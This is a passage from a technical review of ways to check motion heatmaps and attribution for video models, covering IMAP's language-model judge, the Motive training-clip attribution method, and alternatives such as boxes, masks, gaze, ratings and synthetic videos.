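Jun and colleagues suggest that too few heads leave out information and too many dilute it. That could explain a peak at five heads, but its sharpness is surprising because the top five include the top three and make up half of the top ten. With three or ten heads, IMAP's lead over ConceptAttention would shrink from 0.17 to 0.04. Repeating the test on new clips would show whether the peak is real.

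The judge is least reliable on timing. According to the supplement to *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, five people also scored 102 of the maps. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the judge's, but the correlation was only 0.44 for whether a map highlighted things when they moved. This is a serious weakness because timing most clearly separates a map of motion from a map of an object. The judge also receives only 12 of the 49 frames, so it could miss a brief movement.

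In a second check, people and the judge chose between IMAP and ConceptAttention for 51 videos and agreed 88% of the time. This is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because people preferred IMAP in 89% of the comparisons. A judge that always chose IMAP would have agreed with them slightly more often.

The scoring instructions also favour tidy-looking maps. They give the highest shape scores to "coherent limb/torso blobs" with crisp boundaries and penalise scattered highlights. If a generator relies on scattered patches, though, a faithful map should be scattered too. The judge has no information about the generator, so its scores measure how plausible a map looks.

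Jun and colleagues describe the comparison with random heads as a test of faithfulness, but it used the same judge, so it shows only that the selected heads produce more plausible maps. A stronger test would be to disable those heads during generation and see whether people in the videos stopped walking.

Flow could still help detect one of IMAP's failures. In some generated videos, the requested motion never happened, but the map highlighted the object that should have performed it. A judge looking for the right object might accept such a map, whereas flow would show that the object was not moving.

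### Tracing motion to training clips

*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) uses motion masks to find which training clips influence the movement in generated videos. Its method, Motive, uses the masks to determine which of the generator's errors count, not to score explanations.

During training, a generator learns to predict the noise in a corrupted clip. Motive gives the prediction error at each position a weight between 0 and 1, based on how far the content there moves, as estimated by the point tracker AllTracker. It then calculates the gradient of the weighted error, which describes how changing each of the model's 1.4 billion parameters would affect that error. It does the same for a query clip, such as one of a rolling object. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from the training clip should also reduce the error on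 the query, so Motive counts the training clip as influential.

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions by training the generator further on the clips that Motive selected. They took the most influential 10% of 10,000 clips for ten motions, such as rolling, floating and bouncing. The table shows the resulting videos' dynamic degree, a benchmark score for the amount of motion.

| Clips used for further training | Wan2.1, 1.3B | Wan2.2, 5B |
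|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| All | 42.0% | 45.3% |
| Random 10% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| 10% with the most motion | 40.1% | 44.9% |
| 10% selected by Motive without masks | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| 10% selected by Motive with masks | 47.6% | 48.3% |

Selecting the clips with the most motion worked much less well than Motive, which suggests that the masks do not simply lead Motive to clips with a lot of movement. Wu and colleagues also found that average motion was only 4.3% higher in the most influential tenth of the clips than in the least influential tenth (3.85 versus 3.69), and both groups included clips with little motion and clips with a lot.

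This check would be stronger if it included the remaining 80% of clips. Fast clips could strongly help with some motions and strongly interfere with others, in which case both extremes would contain unusually fast clips and have similar averages. The poor results from selecting the clips with the most motion are better evidence, because they come from what the generator learned.

People also preferred the videos made with masks, choosing them over videos from Motive without masks in 46.9% of comparisons. They chose the videos made without masks in 33.1% and called the rest ties.

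A motion mask restricts where errors count, but it doesn't separate movement from appearance within that area. If a striped ball rolls across the frame, errors in its stripes count as much as errors in its path. Two clips might therefore have similar gradients partly because their moving objects look alike.

Like flow masks, these masks include camera movement. Wu and colleagues reduce the influence of clips that seem to contain only camera movement, but they leave fully separating camera motion from object motion to future work. Motive is also slower than ranking clips by amount of motion. For 10,000 clips, Motive takes about 150 hours on one A100 graphics processor, while the ranking takes about 5.5 hours.

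### Boxes, masks, gaze, ratings and synthetic videos

Researchers have several alternatives to optical flow for checking a heatmap. Most identify the right object better than flow does, but few test whether the network used that object.

| Reference | What it records | Main cost | What agreement tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow | Where the image shifts | Running an estimator on each clip | Overlap with image motion |
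| Boxes | The rough position of a person or object | Drawing boxes in many frames | Plausibility |
| Masks for motion phrases | The outline of whatever a phrase describes | Tracing outlines in many frames | Plausibility |
| Human gaze | Where viewers look | Eye tracking with several viewers | Plausibility |
| Ratings | How convincing a map looks | New ratings for every new map | Plausibility |
| Synthetic videos with a known cause | What determines the correct answer | Making videos, then training and testing a network | Faithfulness, if the network uses that cause |

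Boxes identify the relevant person or object even when it is still, but their coverage is limited. Li and colleagues used a subset of UCF-101 with 3,207 videos and boxes around the people performing the actions. For kitchen videos, they had object boxes in only one frame out of 30, so a quick hand movement could fall between two annotated frames. They had no boxes for Something-Something V2, the dataset that depends most on motion. A box also contains background, so a heatmap that highlights the wall between a player's arm and body would still count as correct.

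Segmentation masks follow the outline of an object and avoid most of this background. A mask that an annotator draws for a phrase such as "the man walking around the juggler" can also separate one moving person from another. MeViS was built for this kind of task, so its masks could have been used to check IMAP without relying on a language model, at least where the phrases matched the chosen words. But a mask normally covers the whole person, including parts that don't move.

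Jun and colleagues used masks to test their maps for object names on 343 videos with 124 classes of object. The maps had an average intersection over union of 28.9%, compared with 25.0% for ConceptAttention and up to 63.8% for models trained to segment videos. Masks can therefore rank maps clearly without a judge, but a low score is still ambiguous, as with other overlap scores.

Gaze shows what attracts people's attention, so it can help predict where viewers will look. Li and colleagues distinguish that task from explaining a network. A tennis viewer may look at the player's face or where the ball will land, while the network uses the racquet. Gaze also can't distinguish the racquet from the swing, since both are in the same place.

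Expert ratings can account for details that boxes and gaze leave out. A tennis coach might approve a heatmap because it highlights the turn of the shoulders that distinguishes two strokes, though the network may tell them apart differently. Ratings are also hard to scale. Five people scoring 102 maps on five criteria have to give 2,550 scores, and each new explanation method needs a new set. Boxes and masks take a lot of work to make, but researchers can reuse them for any number of methods.

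Synthetic videos can test faithfulness because the researcher decides what determines the correct label. Suppose every clip contains two moving squares, and the label depends only on which way the left one moves. If both squares have the same colour and start from random positions, no single frame reveals the label. After training, the researcher can reverse the right square's motion to confirm that the network's prediction stays the same, then reverse the left square's motion to confirm that the prediction changes. A faithful heatmap should highlight the left square. Yona and Greenfeld used a similar design with pairs of still photographs.

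A synthetic test needs a cause that is built into its design, and the researcher has to check that the network relies on it. Wu and colleagues' 50 query clips are synthetic, generated with the video model Veo 3 to get clean examples of each motion, but nobody knows which training clips should be influential for them. Even when the cause is known, a method that works on moving squares might fail on a network trained on sports videos, where appearance and movement are much harder to separate.

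The two squares would also directly test flow precision. Both squares are in the flow mask, so a heatmap that highlights only the right square scores 100%, the same as one that highlights only the left. If the right square stayed still, flow precision would distinguish between these heatmaps, but only because the left square, which determines the label, would be the only thing moving.
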